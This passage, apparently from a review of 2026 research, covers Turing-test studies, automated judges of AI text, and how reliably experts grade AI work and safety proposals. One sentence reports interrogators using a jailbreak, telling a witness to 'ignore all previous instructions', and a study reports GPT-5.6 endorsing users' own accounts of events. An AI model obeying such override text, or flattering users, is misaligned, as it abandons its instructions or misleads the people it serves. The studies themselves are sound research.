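The differences add up to 60 points, so the total variation distance (TV) is half that, 0.30, and no judge can be right more than 65% of the time. The best judge labels polished answers "AI" and the rest "human", which correctly identifies 80% of the human answers and 50% of the AI ones.

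A judge does slightly better when shown one answer from each source, as in the standard Turing test. A judge who picks the more human-looking answer, and guesses at random when both are of the same kind, would be right 68.5% of the time. The same formula applies, but with total variation distance (TV) measured over pairs of answers.

Interrogators can also raise the limit on their accuracy by asking better questions. If 60% of people say they don't know some obscure fact and the machine gives that answer only 10% of the time, the total variation distance (TV) for that question is 0.5 and the limit is 75%. Schnell adds that interrogators can choose each question based on the previous answers, whereas someone who reads a finished essay has only the evidence it contains.

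The formula also lets us infer a minimum TV from a judge's accuracy. If any judge is right 90% of the time, TV must be at least 0.8, so other judges who do no better than chance on the same material must be missing a real difference.

### Three-party tests with people

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 workers from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each participant played four rounds as an interrogator and four as a human witness. Interrogators chatted with two witnesses, one human and one machine, on a split screen for up to five minutes. They then judged which was human and said how confident they were and why. The median game had only eight messages.

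Some of the AI witnesses had a prompt with instructions to act as an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Others had only basic instructions and background information. The researchers also included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators could spot an obvious machine. They later ran a 15-minute version with 205 more Prolific workers, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. The table shows how often interrogators picked the machine as the human.

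| AI witness | Students, 5 min | Prolific, 5 min | Prolific, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | – |

All three models with a persona passed, but LLaMa did much better against Prolific workers than against students. The students may have been better interrogators, since they were more accurate with nearly every questioning strategy. They also had an easier job, because the human witnesses were fellow students, so they could ask about campus lunch spots. The comparison can't separate the two explanations.

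Interrogators across both groups mistook GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, which is an odd result for a test of indistinguishability. Reversing all their verdicts would have given an accuracy of 73%, so TV must have been at least about 0.46. The conversations differed considerably, but interrogators usually took the difference as a sign that GPT-4.5 was the human. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human and departs from their idea of an AI. For example, several interrogators chose ELIZA because they didn't expect an AI to be rude or sarcastic. Jones and Bergen add that some real people would presumably also win most of their games, so beating the average human witness doesn't make a witness inhuman.

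The most common strategy was small talk, which interrogators used in 61% of games. They were most accurate when they said something bizarre or tried a "jailbreak", such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions, but few did. It is unclear whether these tricks worked or whether better interrogators happened to use them. Asking about the weather or human experiences was among the least effective strategies, perhaps because training data contain so much writing about what it is like to be human. When explaining their verdicts, interrogators most often cited linguistic style, and many could offer only a gut feeling.

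People who said they knew more about language models or used chatbots more often were not consistently more accurate in either the five-minute or the 15-minute games. Students who thought they had done well generally had, but this wasn't true of the Prolific workers. A few interrogators could still be excellent, but skill is hard to distinguish from luck when each person plays only four games, since about 18 of 284 people would get all four right by guessing.

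### Automated judges on the same conversations

*Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) turns 557 pairs of these five-minute conversations into a test for automated judges. The judge reads both transcripts and says which witness was human. The original interrogators correctly identified the human in 54.6% of these pairs, Claude Opus 4.6 in 77.9%, GPT-5.5 in 75.9% and the detector GPTZero in 89.4%.

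By the reversed formula, GPTZero's score implies a TV of at least 0.79 for this mix of witnesses. So the conversations held plenty of evidence about which witness was human, but the people conducting them mostly failed to use it. However, the best automated judges were released after the models they judged and may have been trained on those models' output. The transcripts are also public, and if a judge had memorised some of them, its score on those could not be used to measure the evidence in the text.

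The persona made both people and general-purpose language models less accurate. People's accuracy fell from 68.5% without a persona to 39.9% with one, Claude Opus 4.6's from 95.8% to 59.0%, and GPT-5.5's from 93.4% to 57.6%. GPTZero was hardly affected, but it identified ELIZA only 59% of the time, while the two language models identified it every time. Hager and colleagues suggest that GPTZero has learned the statistical patterns of language models' text and so misses a machine whose text lacks them. Since GPTZero and the language models fail on different witnesses, combining them might work better than using either alone.

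The automated judges read conversations that someone else had steered, which seems to make little difference to how well people judge. In a two-party test, where each interrogator talks to a single witness, Rathi and colleagues found that live interrogators were right 64% of the time. Fifty other students who only read the transcripts were right 60% of the time, and the difference was not statistically significant. Either the interrogators' questions weren't very revealing, or the interrogators gained little from choosing them. GPT-4o was right only 49% of the time on the same transcripts because it called 81% of the witnesses human, so the good results for automated judges depend on newer models or specialised detectors.

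### Encoding, readout and meta-readout

When an interrogator fails, the evidence may be missing or the interrogator may not be using it. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, separate these possibilities and add a further question about self-knowledge:

- Encoding: is the information about the source in the text?
- Readout: does the judge use it?
- Meta-readout: can the judge say what they used?

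The researchers used short written answers to the *Strange Stories*, a psychological test about why characters in a story lie, joke or misunderstand each other. They kept only correct answers, so that mistakes would not reveal who wrote them, and paired each AI answer with a human answer to the same story. Each of 3,824 people saw one pair, with no live questioning. Some were told to pick the AI answer and others the human answer, and all explained their choice. About half saw answers by GPT-4 and half saw answers by GPT-5. Each model also judged the pairs containing its own answers.

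To measure encoding, Zhao and colleagues scored every answer on 12 features, including length, typos, punctuation and redundancy, and fitted a statistical model to predict which answer in a pair was human. It was right 98.3% of the time when the other answer came from GPT-4 and 92.5% when it came from GPT-5. GPT-5 wrote more like a person, but its answers were still easy to recognise for a judge who knew how to weigh the features.

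To measure readout, they fitted the same kind of model to the interrogators' choices. Its weights indicate which features swayed people and in which direction. The approach resembles the lens model from older research on judgment. The researchers then calculated alignment, the cosine of the angle between the two sets of weights:

alignment = (e · r) / (|e| |r|)

Here e is the list of weights that best predicts the true source, and r is the list that best predicts the judges' choices. Alignment is 1 if the judges weigh the features in the ideal proportions and −1 if they weigh every feature in the wrong direction but otherwise in those proportions. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for finding the AI answer and the second for finding the human one.

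| Judges | Source of AI answers | d′ | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-4 | 1.36 / 1.10 | 0.78 / 0.70 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.79 / −1.11 | 0.57 / −0.76 |
| People | GPT-5 | 0.77 / 0.27 | 0.62 / 0.35 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 2.09 / 2.01 | 0.92 / 0.92 |

These d′ values are averages over pairs with only eight judgments per task, and each judgment was a choice between two answers. They can be compared with each other within the table, but not with the d′ of readers who judged single articles or faces.

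Interrogators were much worse at identifying GPT-5 than GPT-4, only partly because the evidence was weaker. GPT-4's answers were much longer than people's, so length was a good clue. GPT-5's answers were not much longer, but interrogators kept relying on length and made little use of punctuation and typos, which had become better clues. GPT-4 as a judge used length more crudely, tending to choose the longer answer whether it was looking for the AI or the human, which explains its negative d′.

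A similar failure to use an available cue appears in group chats. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), AI participants wrote messages that were on average more than three times as long as people's, yet the AI examiners were right only 46.9% of the time, less often than the human examiners.

GPT-5 judged these pairs extremely well, but it was judging its own answers. Familiarity with its own style may have helped, and the result doesn't show that it would judge another model's text equally well.

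For meta-readout, GPT-4o coded which features each explanation mentioned and whether the judge took them as signs of a human or an AI. Two researchers checked a tenth of the explanations and mostly agreed with the coding. The features that judges cited were then compared with those that predicted their choices. People's explanations of their choices about GPT-4 had an alignment of about 0.63 with their behaviour, compared with only 0.30 for GPT-5's explanations. GPT-5 named many of the features it used but got some of their directions wrong. For example, it described a detailed answer as a sign of AI, but it was more likely to judge an answer human when it had more detail.

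People did comparatively well here, but this is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it sounds. Each person made one judgment, so the weights describe the group. The group's explanations could match its choices on average even if many individuals were wrong about why they made theirs. The researchers also built the list of 12 features from cues that judges had mentioned, so a cue that everyone used but nobody could name would be missing. When people had to find GPT-5's answer, the features they mentioned overlapped with the ones they used no more than expected by chance.

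### When experience helps

Daily work with AI text made a very large difference in Russell and colleagues' study, but frequent chatbot use made no consistent difference in Jones and Bergen's. Zhao and colleagues found that frequent use helped in one of four comparisons, in which people had to find GPT-5's answer. In that comparison, people who used chatbots at least a few times a week had a higher d′. They had also stopped relying on length and paid attention to punctuation and typos.

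Experience with AI also seems to help people judge speech. In *Human or Machine?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 397 people listened to short recorded conversations and decided whether one of the speakers was a person or a machine. Those most familiar with AI were right 78.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for those least familiar. Age may account for some of the gap, since younger people also did better. Even the best of the nine speech systems passed as human only 31% of the time. Listeners could hear flat intonation and a lack of hesitation, and experience is more useful when the cues are that plain.

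One likely reason for the mixed results is that "experience" covers very different things. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes twice a week sees far less AI text than a professional editor does, and almost all of it is in the polite default style. A persona prompt replaces that style with slang and lower-case typing, so an interrogator who has learned that chatbots are formal may mistake the machine for the human. Practice without feedback doesn't appear to help, since the transcript readers in Rathi and colleagues' study judged 50 conversations each and did not improve.

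Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, show how such a cue can mislead. They expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail a Turing test in Finnish, because training data contain relatively little Finnish and everyday Finnish differs a lot from the formal language. Of the people who signed up, 83% used language models at least monthly. In the final verdicts, 17 of the 36 judges were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided, though this is too few judges to rule out moderate skill. The researchers also scored each strategy behind the judges' verdicts by subtracting wrong verdicts from right ones and dividing by the total, so 0 means chance. Judging by language, usually by whether an answer sounded colloquial, scored −0.35 over 58 verdicts. Probing for known limitations of language models scored 0.29, but over only 24 verdicts and just short of statistical significance.

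The judges' knowledge of the subject may also matter. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers in which the model had the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. What it lacked is close to what Collins calls collective tacit knowledge. Only someone who belongs to the community is likely to notice its absence, so a heavy chatbot user who has never climbed might miss it.

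The amount of text explains less than one might expect. Russell and colleagues' articles were hundreds of words long, while messages in Jones and Bergen's tests were limited to 300 characters. But interrogators still did no better than chance when the games were three times as long, or in the Finnish games, which lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. Hager and colleagues also found no simple relation between the length of a conversation and accuracy. In theory, extra text can't lower the best possible accuracy, but it doesn't necessarily raise it, and it doesn't help interrogators who misread the evidence they already have. Even the short *Strange Stories* answers contained enough information for the statistical model to be right more than 90% of the time.

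The wording of the task is a less obvious factor. With one human answer and one AI answer, finding the AI and finding the human are logically the same task, yet people were clearly better at finding the AI. Perhaps people think about whichever one they are told to look for, and knowledge of chatbots helps only when they are thinking about machines. That would fit the lack of a benefit in Jones and Bergen's games, where interrogators had to pick the human. This guess rests on a single positive result, but an organiser could easily test it by changing the question.

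These studies differ in too many ways for a comparison to show which factor matters most. None of them had people like Russell and colleagues' editors converse live with a model posing as a human. Jones and Bergen propose something close to this: recruiting experts in AI or psychology, paying interrogators for accuracy and letting them practise with feedback.

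## Professionals who grade AI work in their own field

The organisers of a Turing test know which witness is human, so they can mark every verdict right or wrong, but there is no answer key for the quality of a legal memo or a reply to someone in distress. Organisations that test AI systems on such work usually hire professionals in the field to grade it, and check the graders mainly by comparing them with each other. In some studies the professionals agree almost perfectly, and in others barely more than chance would predict. Much of this difference comes from the questions the organisations ask them.

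### Judging the whole piece of work

OpenAI released the benchmark GDPval in September 2025 to measure how well AI models do ordinary professional work. It contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience built the tasks from their own work and supplied a finished product for each, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck.

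OpenAI has published 220 of the tasks. For these, people in the same occupation read the request and ranked unlabelled work by AI models and the human professional. They could weigh style, layout and relevance as well as correctness, and they wrote detailed justifications. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Every model attempted every task three times and three graders judged each attempt, giving 1,980 comparisons per model. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, did at least as well as the human in 47.6% of them.

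The blinding was imperfect. OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name, so a grader with strong feelings about AI could sometimes have recognized the AI's work and marked it down.

To measure agreement, the researchers scored each verdict as 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. For two verdicts H₁ and H₂ on the same attempt,

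agreement = average of (1 − |H₁ − H₂|)

Two graders score 1 for agreement if they give the same verdict, 0 if they have opposite preferences, and 0.5 if only one of them calls a tie. On this measure, the experts averaged 70.8% agreement with each other, and an automated judge built on GPT-5 averaged 65.7% agreement with the experts.

Neither agreement figure allows for chance, so the five-point gap between them doesn't show that the automated judge is almost as good as another expert. GPT-4o beat the human in 12.5% of comparisons. Ignoring ties, two graders who picked winners at random at that rate would agree 78% of the time, and a program that always preferred the human's work, without opening the files, would agree with the experts 87.5% of the time. For GPT-5, which won 39% of the time, chance agreement is about 52%. If the experts agreed on 71% of GPT-5's work, kappa would be .39. The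 true value is probably lower, because the experts agreed most about the weakest models.

Patwardhan and colleagues say they did not report kappa because their verdicts fall on an ordered scale. This isn't a very good reason, since weighted kappa and Krippendorff's alpha both handle ordered scores. The researchers are more cautious about the automated judge and still recommend human experts. The judge agreed less well with experts on the stronger OpenAI models, perhaps because language models tend to favour their own output. Others do not use human experts at all. *WorkFactory* (2026), for example, ranks models on GDPval-AA, a version of GDPval in which a language model makes all the comparisons.

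In a follow-up, the researchers took tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to the human and showed the work to other experts from the same occupation. These experts thought GPT-5's work was better in 23% of their ratings. They rated it bad or catastrophic in about 29%, and acceptable but weaker than the human's in most of the rest. So a single GDPval verdict is not very reliable, although an average over 1,980 of them can still be a fairly stable estimate of how often professionals prefer a model's work.

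The Remote Labor Index also has evaluators judge the whole piece of work. The evaluators, who are trained workers and subject experts, choose between three grades: the AI's work would not satisfy a reasonable client, it is as good as the professional's, or it is better. Almost everything failed, so their 94.4% agreement on passing and failing is weak evidence of reliability. Mazeika and colleagues also had evaluators judge which of two AI agents came closer to completing the project. On these three-way comparisons, evaluators agreed 56.9% of the time. If all three answers were equally common, chance agreement would be 33% and kappa about .35. This kappa is only roughly comparable to the one for GDPval, but in both cases people who compared whole deliverables agreed clearly more than chance and still differed a great deal.

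### Checking the work against a list

In November 2026 Google DeepMind reported far higher agreement on tasks that look quite similar. Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026), in *MKA*, set AI agents 200 professional tasks that depend on reading images such as blueprints, maps and X-rays. In one task, the agent must recognise a city from an unlabelled map, combine several layers of data on its buildings and sunlight, and write a report ranking the five council buildings best suited to solar panels.

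A professional spent three to eight hours preparing each task and wrote a rubric for it. The rubrics average 71 criteria, and each criterion contains the expected value or property. A grader may have to check that a table names the right building, but does not have to decide whether the council would be happy with the report.

Three experts, who did not know which model had done the work, independently graded one deliverable for each of 50 tasks. Any two of them gave the same verdict on 99.8% of criteria, with a kappa of .996. An automated judge using OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna agreed with the experts 96.2% of the time (kappa = .91). It didn't need the input files because the rubric contained the answers. The judge was more likely to pass a criterion the experts failed (7.1%) than to fail one they passed (2.1%).

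The study covered only criteria in the top three of five weight levels, about half of all the criteria. The simpler explanation Singh and colleagues give for the near-unanimity is that their criteria require objective facts.

This helps because a developer can see exactly which number is wrong, and an automated judge can grade every new model in the same way at low cost. But the method moves expert judgment to the writing of the rubric, where nobody has measured agreement. One professional chose the 71 criteria and their weights, and a second reviewed the task. Other professionals writing a rubric for the same task might have chosen quite different criteria. The 99.8% therefore measures how consistently experts can apply a given rubric, not whether they would have agreed on the rubric itself.

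Singh and colleagues also used rubrics to score work on GDPval, and one result hints that a checklist can miss flaws in appearance. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 88.1% when it could view images, and so check its own pages, and 88.2% when it could not. Human graders had paid close attention to appearance. Formatting errors were the main reason GPT-5 lost in GDPval, and its win rate rose by five percentage points with a prompt that included an instruction to inspect its finished pages. This comparison is only suggestive, because the models are about a year apart and Gemini may lay out pages well without looking at them.

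In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared two ways for lawyers to grade AI work. They varied the prompt to have Claude Opus 4.6 answer 30 tasks from commercial legal practice at three levels of quality. Lawyers from the same pool then graded the answers by scoring them against expert-written rubrics and by choosing the better of two answers. Rankings based on the choices had an average correlation of .908 with the intended order, compared with .150 for rankings based on rubric scores. Choosing also took less than half as long as scoring.

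A single choice matched the intended order only about 67% of the time. The high correlation came from combining around 50 choices per task. Combining a similar number of rubric scores helped much less, so careless or inconsistent scoring doesn't fully explain the rubrics' poor results. The rubrics seem to have left out much of what separated the better answers from the worse ones. However, the intended order came from the researchers' own prompts. A lawyer with over 30 years' experience considered the differences realistic, but a rubric could do badly on this test and still capture things that matter to clients.

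Rubrics can also require things that competent professionals leave out. For the Chinese medical benchmark in *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), physicians wrote 30 criteria for each case. Other physicians then answered 285 of the cases, and an independent group of physicians graded the answers, which met an average of 10.2 criteria. Many of the physicians involved were residents, which may have lowered the scores, but a typical doctor's answer is unlikely to be missing two-thirds of what it needs. Doctors probably write shorter answers than the rubrics require. If so, the score partly rewards thoroughness, which language models can easily provide.

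Even a good list of criteria doesn't establish how many an acceptable answer must meet. Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, built rubrics from instructors' solutions to business school cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88.4% with partial credit, but met every criterion on only 49.6% of questions. The rubrics give every criterion equal weight, so neither score distinguishes a trivial omission from one that ruins the analysis, as an instructor reading the answers could.

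### Physicians who disagree about the same answer

HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark of answers to health questions, also uses rubrics, but most of its shared criteria call for some judgment. They cover, for example, whether an answer hedges appropriately, asks for missing context or sends the person to emergency care. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, each consisting of one criterion applied to one answer. Nearly all cases had two graders.

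The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They passed answers 77% of the time, so two physicians passing answers at random at that rate would disagree on about 35% of cases. This gives a kappa of roughly .36, close to the figures for whole deliverables in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index.

To find where the differences came from, Borgohain and Mariathas fitted a model of the form

verdict = overall average + physician effect + criterion effect + remainder

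The physician effect, which measures how lenient a physician is in general, accounted for 2.4% of the variance in verdicts. The criterion effect, which measures how easy a criterion is to meet, accounted for 15.8%. Neither effect explained the remaining 81.8%.

The researchers interpret these figures using the book *Noise*, by Kahneman and two co-authors. The book distinguishes level noise, which is a judge's general leniency or strictness, from pattern noise, which is a judge's own reaction to a particular case, and occasion noise, which makes the same judge decide differently on another day. The researchers interpret the 81.8% as pattern noise and occasion noise.

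That figure is too high, because the model has no term for the case. If two physicians both pass a good answer and both fail a bad one, they agree completely, but the difference between the answers still ends up in the remainder. The figure can be roughly corrected, because when verdicts are 0 or 1, the variance within a case is half the probability that two physicians differ. They differed about 22% of the time, so the variance within cases is about .11, or 61% of the total of .18. General leniency makes up 2.4 points of this, leaving about 59% for pattern noise and occasion noise. The other 39% comes from differences between cases that the physicians agreed on, with the criterion accounting for 15.8 points and the particular answer for about 23.

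Even after this correction, most of the variance comes from physicians reacting differently to the same case, and the researchers had little success predicting when they would. No two of the 26 medical specialties differed significantly in their disagreement rates. Removing the verdicts of seven unusual physicians lowered the overall rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Models based on the meaning of the text could not predict disagreement at all.

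Missing information was the best predictor of disagreement between graders. In a separate process, physicians had labelled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Graders disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded. They disagreed on 13.4% of cases where the medicine itself was uncertain, about as often as where nothing was uncertain (13.2%). Graders may be filling gaps in a conversation with different assumptions about the patient. Supplying the missing details would probably reduce disagreement only modestly, since these labels explain about 3% of the variation in it.

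### Three psychiatrists and one rubric

Disagreement was much more systematic in a smaller study of mental-health answers. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) wrote 90 messages from imaginary users and collected 360 responses to them from four models. Three certified psychiatrists rated each response on eight factors without knowing which model had written it, using a five-point scale with a written description of every level. Before rating, they spent 90 minutes together discussing the scales and practising on examples.

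The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in ratings that comes from differences between the responses. The rest comes from differences between raters and from error. By a common convention, an ICC below .40 is poor, and the ICCs for all eight factors were well below that. The table also gives each psychiatrist's average rating. The best score on every factor is 5, so a 5 for severity means no foreseeable harm.

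| Factor | ICC | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | .087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | .161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | .186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | .204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | .204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | .256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | .274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
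| Active listening | .295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

The three psychiatrists disagreed most about responses that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, where their ratings were an average of 0.60 points from the group's mean. They disagreed least about responses on ADHD, where the average was 0.46 points. The gap between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but small, and each topic had only 36 responses. The result is still uncomfortable because developers especially want reliable labels on suicide.

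After the psychiatrists rated the responses, the researchers interviewed each of them for 45 to 60 minutes. Rater A looked first for anything that could hurt someone and was fairly content if a response avoided it. Rater B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and thought a safe but cold response could fail because the user would close the chat. Rater C stressed that the same words could suit one cultural community and be wrong for another.

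These outlooks fit some of the scores. Rater C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 for boundaries, and explained that a high grade required the chatbot to remind users that it was an AI and not a professional. Rater A was satisfied if a response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Rater C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 responses that Rater A gave a 4.

Jafari and colleagues' description of Rater C fits the harm scores less well. They say Rater C saw the most danger in the responses, but this treats a high harm score as bad. Under their rubric a high score means little harm, so Rater C judged the responses safer than the other two raters did, while being the hardest to please on empathy and boundaries. Those judgments may well be consistent with each other.

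The interviews also came after the ratings, and people can be wrong about the basis of their own judgments. The psychiatrists do not seem to have kept the eight factors separate when rating. Their ratings for severity and likelihood of harm, which are different things, had a correlation of .91. Rater B's scores for empathy and boundaries had a correlation of .90, while Rater C's were almost unrelated.

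### Whether to average disagreement away

The usual response to noisy judges is to hire more of them and take the average. Errors that point in different directions then cancel out, and a standard formula predicts how quickly. If one judge has reliability r, the average of k similar judges has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Across all factors, a single psychiatrist had an ICC of .269. The formula gives .53 for the average of three psychiatrists and .79 for ten. Combining judgments worked well for the lawyers who compared legal answers, whose individual choices were only 67% accurate but together recovered almost the whole intended order.

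Much disagreement is also probably error. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed more when information was missing, but not when the medicine itself was uncertain. They also cite a study in which pathologists who reviewed borderline breast biopsies a second time repeated their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time, which is hard to attribute to differing clinical philosophies.

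Jafari and colleagues object that an average can stand for a view that nobody holds. On their boundaries scale, if Rater A gives a response a 4 and Rater C gives it a 2, the average is 3, which the rubric describes as a response with a partial disclaimer that is still mildly over-directive. Neither psychiatrist thought the response fit that description. An AI model trained on such averages would learn a compromise that no clinician chose. For boundaries, the formula also implies that about 42 psychiatrists would be needed to reach a reliability of .80. The result would still depend on how many of them shared Rater C's standard, so whoever chose the panel would in effect choose the policy.

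They therefore recommend recording disagreement instead of removing it. Experts would state their clinical outlook before rating, and developers would keep each expert's ratings and send the most disputed kinds of response to a human for review. A crisis line could give more weight to clinicians whose approach suits its callers. This is harder for developers of a general chatbot, who can't know whether the next user will be curious about coping strategies or in immediate danger.

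This argument is weakest where it infers that disagreement is legitimate because it is consistent. A rater who misreads a scale will misread it consistently. The study also had only one psychiatrist for each outlook, so it can't separate the effect of the outlook from that of the person. Three psychiatrists who all put safety first might have differed just as much. In HealthBench, where 186 physicians answered narrower yes-or-no questions, consistent differences in leniency were tiny.

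The rubric may have caused part of the dispute over boundaries. Its description of a 2 begins with "No disclaimer", while a 4 requires a clear statement of the chatbot's role and a recommendation of professional care where needed. A response that recommends a doctor but never mentions being an AI partly fits both. Rater C seems to have scored the missing disclaimer and Rater A the referral. One more sentence in the rubric could have specified how to score such a response, and the raters might then have agreed as well as the experts in MKA did. Jafari and colleagues doubt that more discussion would help, because it could push experts into conformity or require one of them to give up a defensible position. But the psychiatrists could agree on whether a disclaimer is present while still disagreeing about whether it should be. With separate questions, an organiser could average the answers about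 what a response contains and report the split over what it should contain.

Averaging also doesn't help when most judges overlook a feature, which matters if an organiser wants to save money by asking the public. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) studied when GPT-5.6 endorsed users' own accounts of events, for example by agreeing that someone else was to blame, in responses to people who were venting or asking for advice on Reddit. Lay raters, by majority vote, identified only 60% of the instances that two clinically trained raters had both identified. They also rated responses written as a friend about as helpful as those written as a therapist, although the "friend" endorsed users' accounts more often. The lay raters may have missed some instances partly because they had a different idea of what counts as agreeing, since the clinically trained raters were applying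 the researchers' definitions. Still, low agreement among professionals is no reason to assume that other people would do as well.

The most useful missing evidence is repeat ratings by the same experts, which would be easy to collect. No psychiatrist rated the same response twice, and no HealthBench physician judged the same case twice, so neither study shows whether the raters' differences of opinion would last. If Rater C saw the same responses a month later and gave different scores, the change would be error, and averaging would be the right remedy. If Rater C gave the same 2s for the same reason, adding raters would only establish how many psychiatrists share that standard, and a developer would still have to decide whether to follow it.

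## Safety researchers who choose between research proposals

Asking an expert the same question twice can show whether a judgment is stable, but not whether it is right. Judgments about research proposals are especially hard to check. A project takes months or years, and its value may only become clear once other people build on it. Hardly anyone carries out the rejected proposals, so a mentor who turns down a good idea rarely finds out. The chosen proposals get staff and money, which help them succeed whether or not the choice was a good one. People who choose between proposals therefore rarely get the rapid, unequivocal feedback that Kahneman and Klein think skilled intuition needs.

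AI companies have become interested in this kind of judgment because they hope to automate AI safety research, and an automated researcher that picks poor projects could waste a lot of time and computing power.

### Two committees for the same papers

The best baseline for how much researchers agree when judging research comes from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. In 2014, its programme chairs randomly split the reviewers into two committees and sent 170 of the 1,678 submissions to both (Cortes and Lawrence, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, 2021). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger version from 2021, with 882 papers. The committees did not know that anyone else was reviewing the same paper.

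In 2021, the two committees reached opposite decisions on 23.0% of papers. Each accepted about 23%, so they would have disagreed on 35.1% if they had chosen at random. That gives a kappa of about .35, close to the figure for the physicians in HealthBench. Of the papers one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%. The 2014 results were very similar.

The two committees' average scores for each paper correlated at about .58. Nearly every paper had at least three reviewers per committee, so the formula for averaging judges implies a reliability of only about .3 for a single reviewer. Some of the disagreement was over borderline papers, and the disagreement rate falls to 16.0% if near misses count as agreement. But the committees did not agree much better about the best work. One committee picked 29 papers for special presentation and the other picked 25, and only three were on both lists.

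Knowing the work well doesn't seem to prevent disagreement about its merit. When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked co-authors to rank the papers they had written together, the co-authors disagreed on the papers' relative merits about a third of the time. They were also judging finished papers, whereas someone who judges a proposal has to guess what the results will be.

### How TASTE collects its labels

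In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models can choose between AI safety proposals as experienced researchers would. They started with 93 proposals that researchers had written for the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have motivated each proposal, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed a test for. Baig and colleagues discarded poor questions and added some of their own, which left 45 prompts. Opus 4.6 then wrote 80 proposals for each prompt, and several rounds of mostly automated selection reduced these to three per prompt, or 135 in total.

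Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience judged the proposals, with four researchers on each prompt. They first worked alone and had 90 minutes for five prompts, or about six minutes per proposal. They gave each proposal an overall score from 1, for a typical language model's idea, to 5, for one worthy of a full-time safety researcher. They also rated their confidence on each prompt as weak, medium or strong. The four then split into two pairs, and each pair spent an hour discussing its disagreements on the five prompts. Afterwards each researcher revised their own scores, and partners did not have to agree.

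The two pairs of researchers can be checked against each other. To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues took a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same prompt and counted how often the researchers in the other pair shared it. They left out ties, so guessing would give 50% agreement.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
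| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Before discussion, ten experienced researchers agreed about as often as they would have by chance. The headline improvement in agreement, from 53% to 68%, compares all the judgments before discussion with only the strong-confidence judgments after it. Even 68% agreement corresponds to a kappa of .36, about the same as for the NeurIPS committees.

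Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs in which the researcher's two scores differed by at least two points. Among strong-confidence judgments after discussion, this raised agreement to 83% but left fewer than 20 pairs. To get more, they also compared proposals written for different prompts, which is possible because every proposal has a score on the same scale. This gave 166 pairs. One proposal appeared in 40 of them, so they capped each proposal at ten appearances, leaving 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. They estimate that other researchers agree with the labels on these pairs 77% of the time.

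The 77% is an estimate because often no researcher from the other discussion pairs had scored both proposals. Baig and colleagues therefore drew one outside researcher's score for each proposal at random and counted the higher-scoring proposal as the preferred one. The two scores may come from different people, so a strict researcher might give the better proposal a 2 while a lenient one gives the worse proposal a 3. Baig and colleagues also report the more usual measure of agreement, which uses only pairs where the same outside researcher scored both proposals. That figure was 83%, but it covers only 50 of the 92 pairs, while the 77% covers 85, all but the seven that ended in ties.

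Neither figure is very firm. When Baig and colleagues chose at random which pairs to drop under the cap, the estimate ranged from 70% to 82%. When they left out the four most frequent proposals, 52 pairs remained and the estimate was about 70%.

### Whether discussion improves judgment

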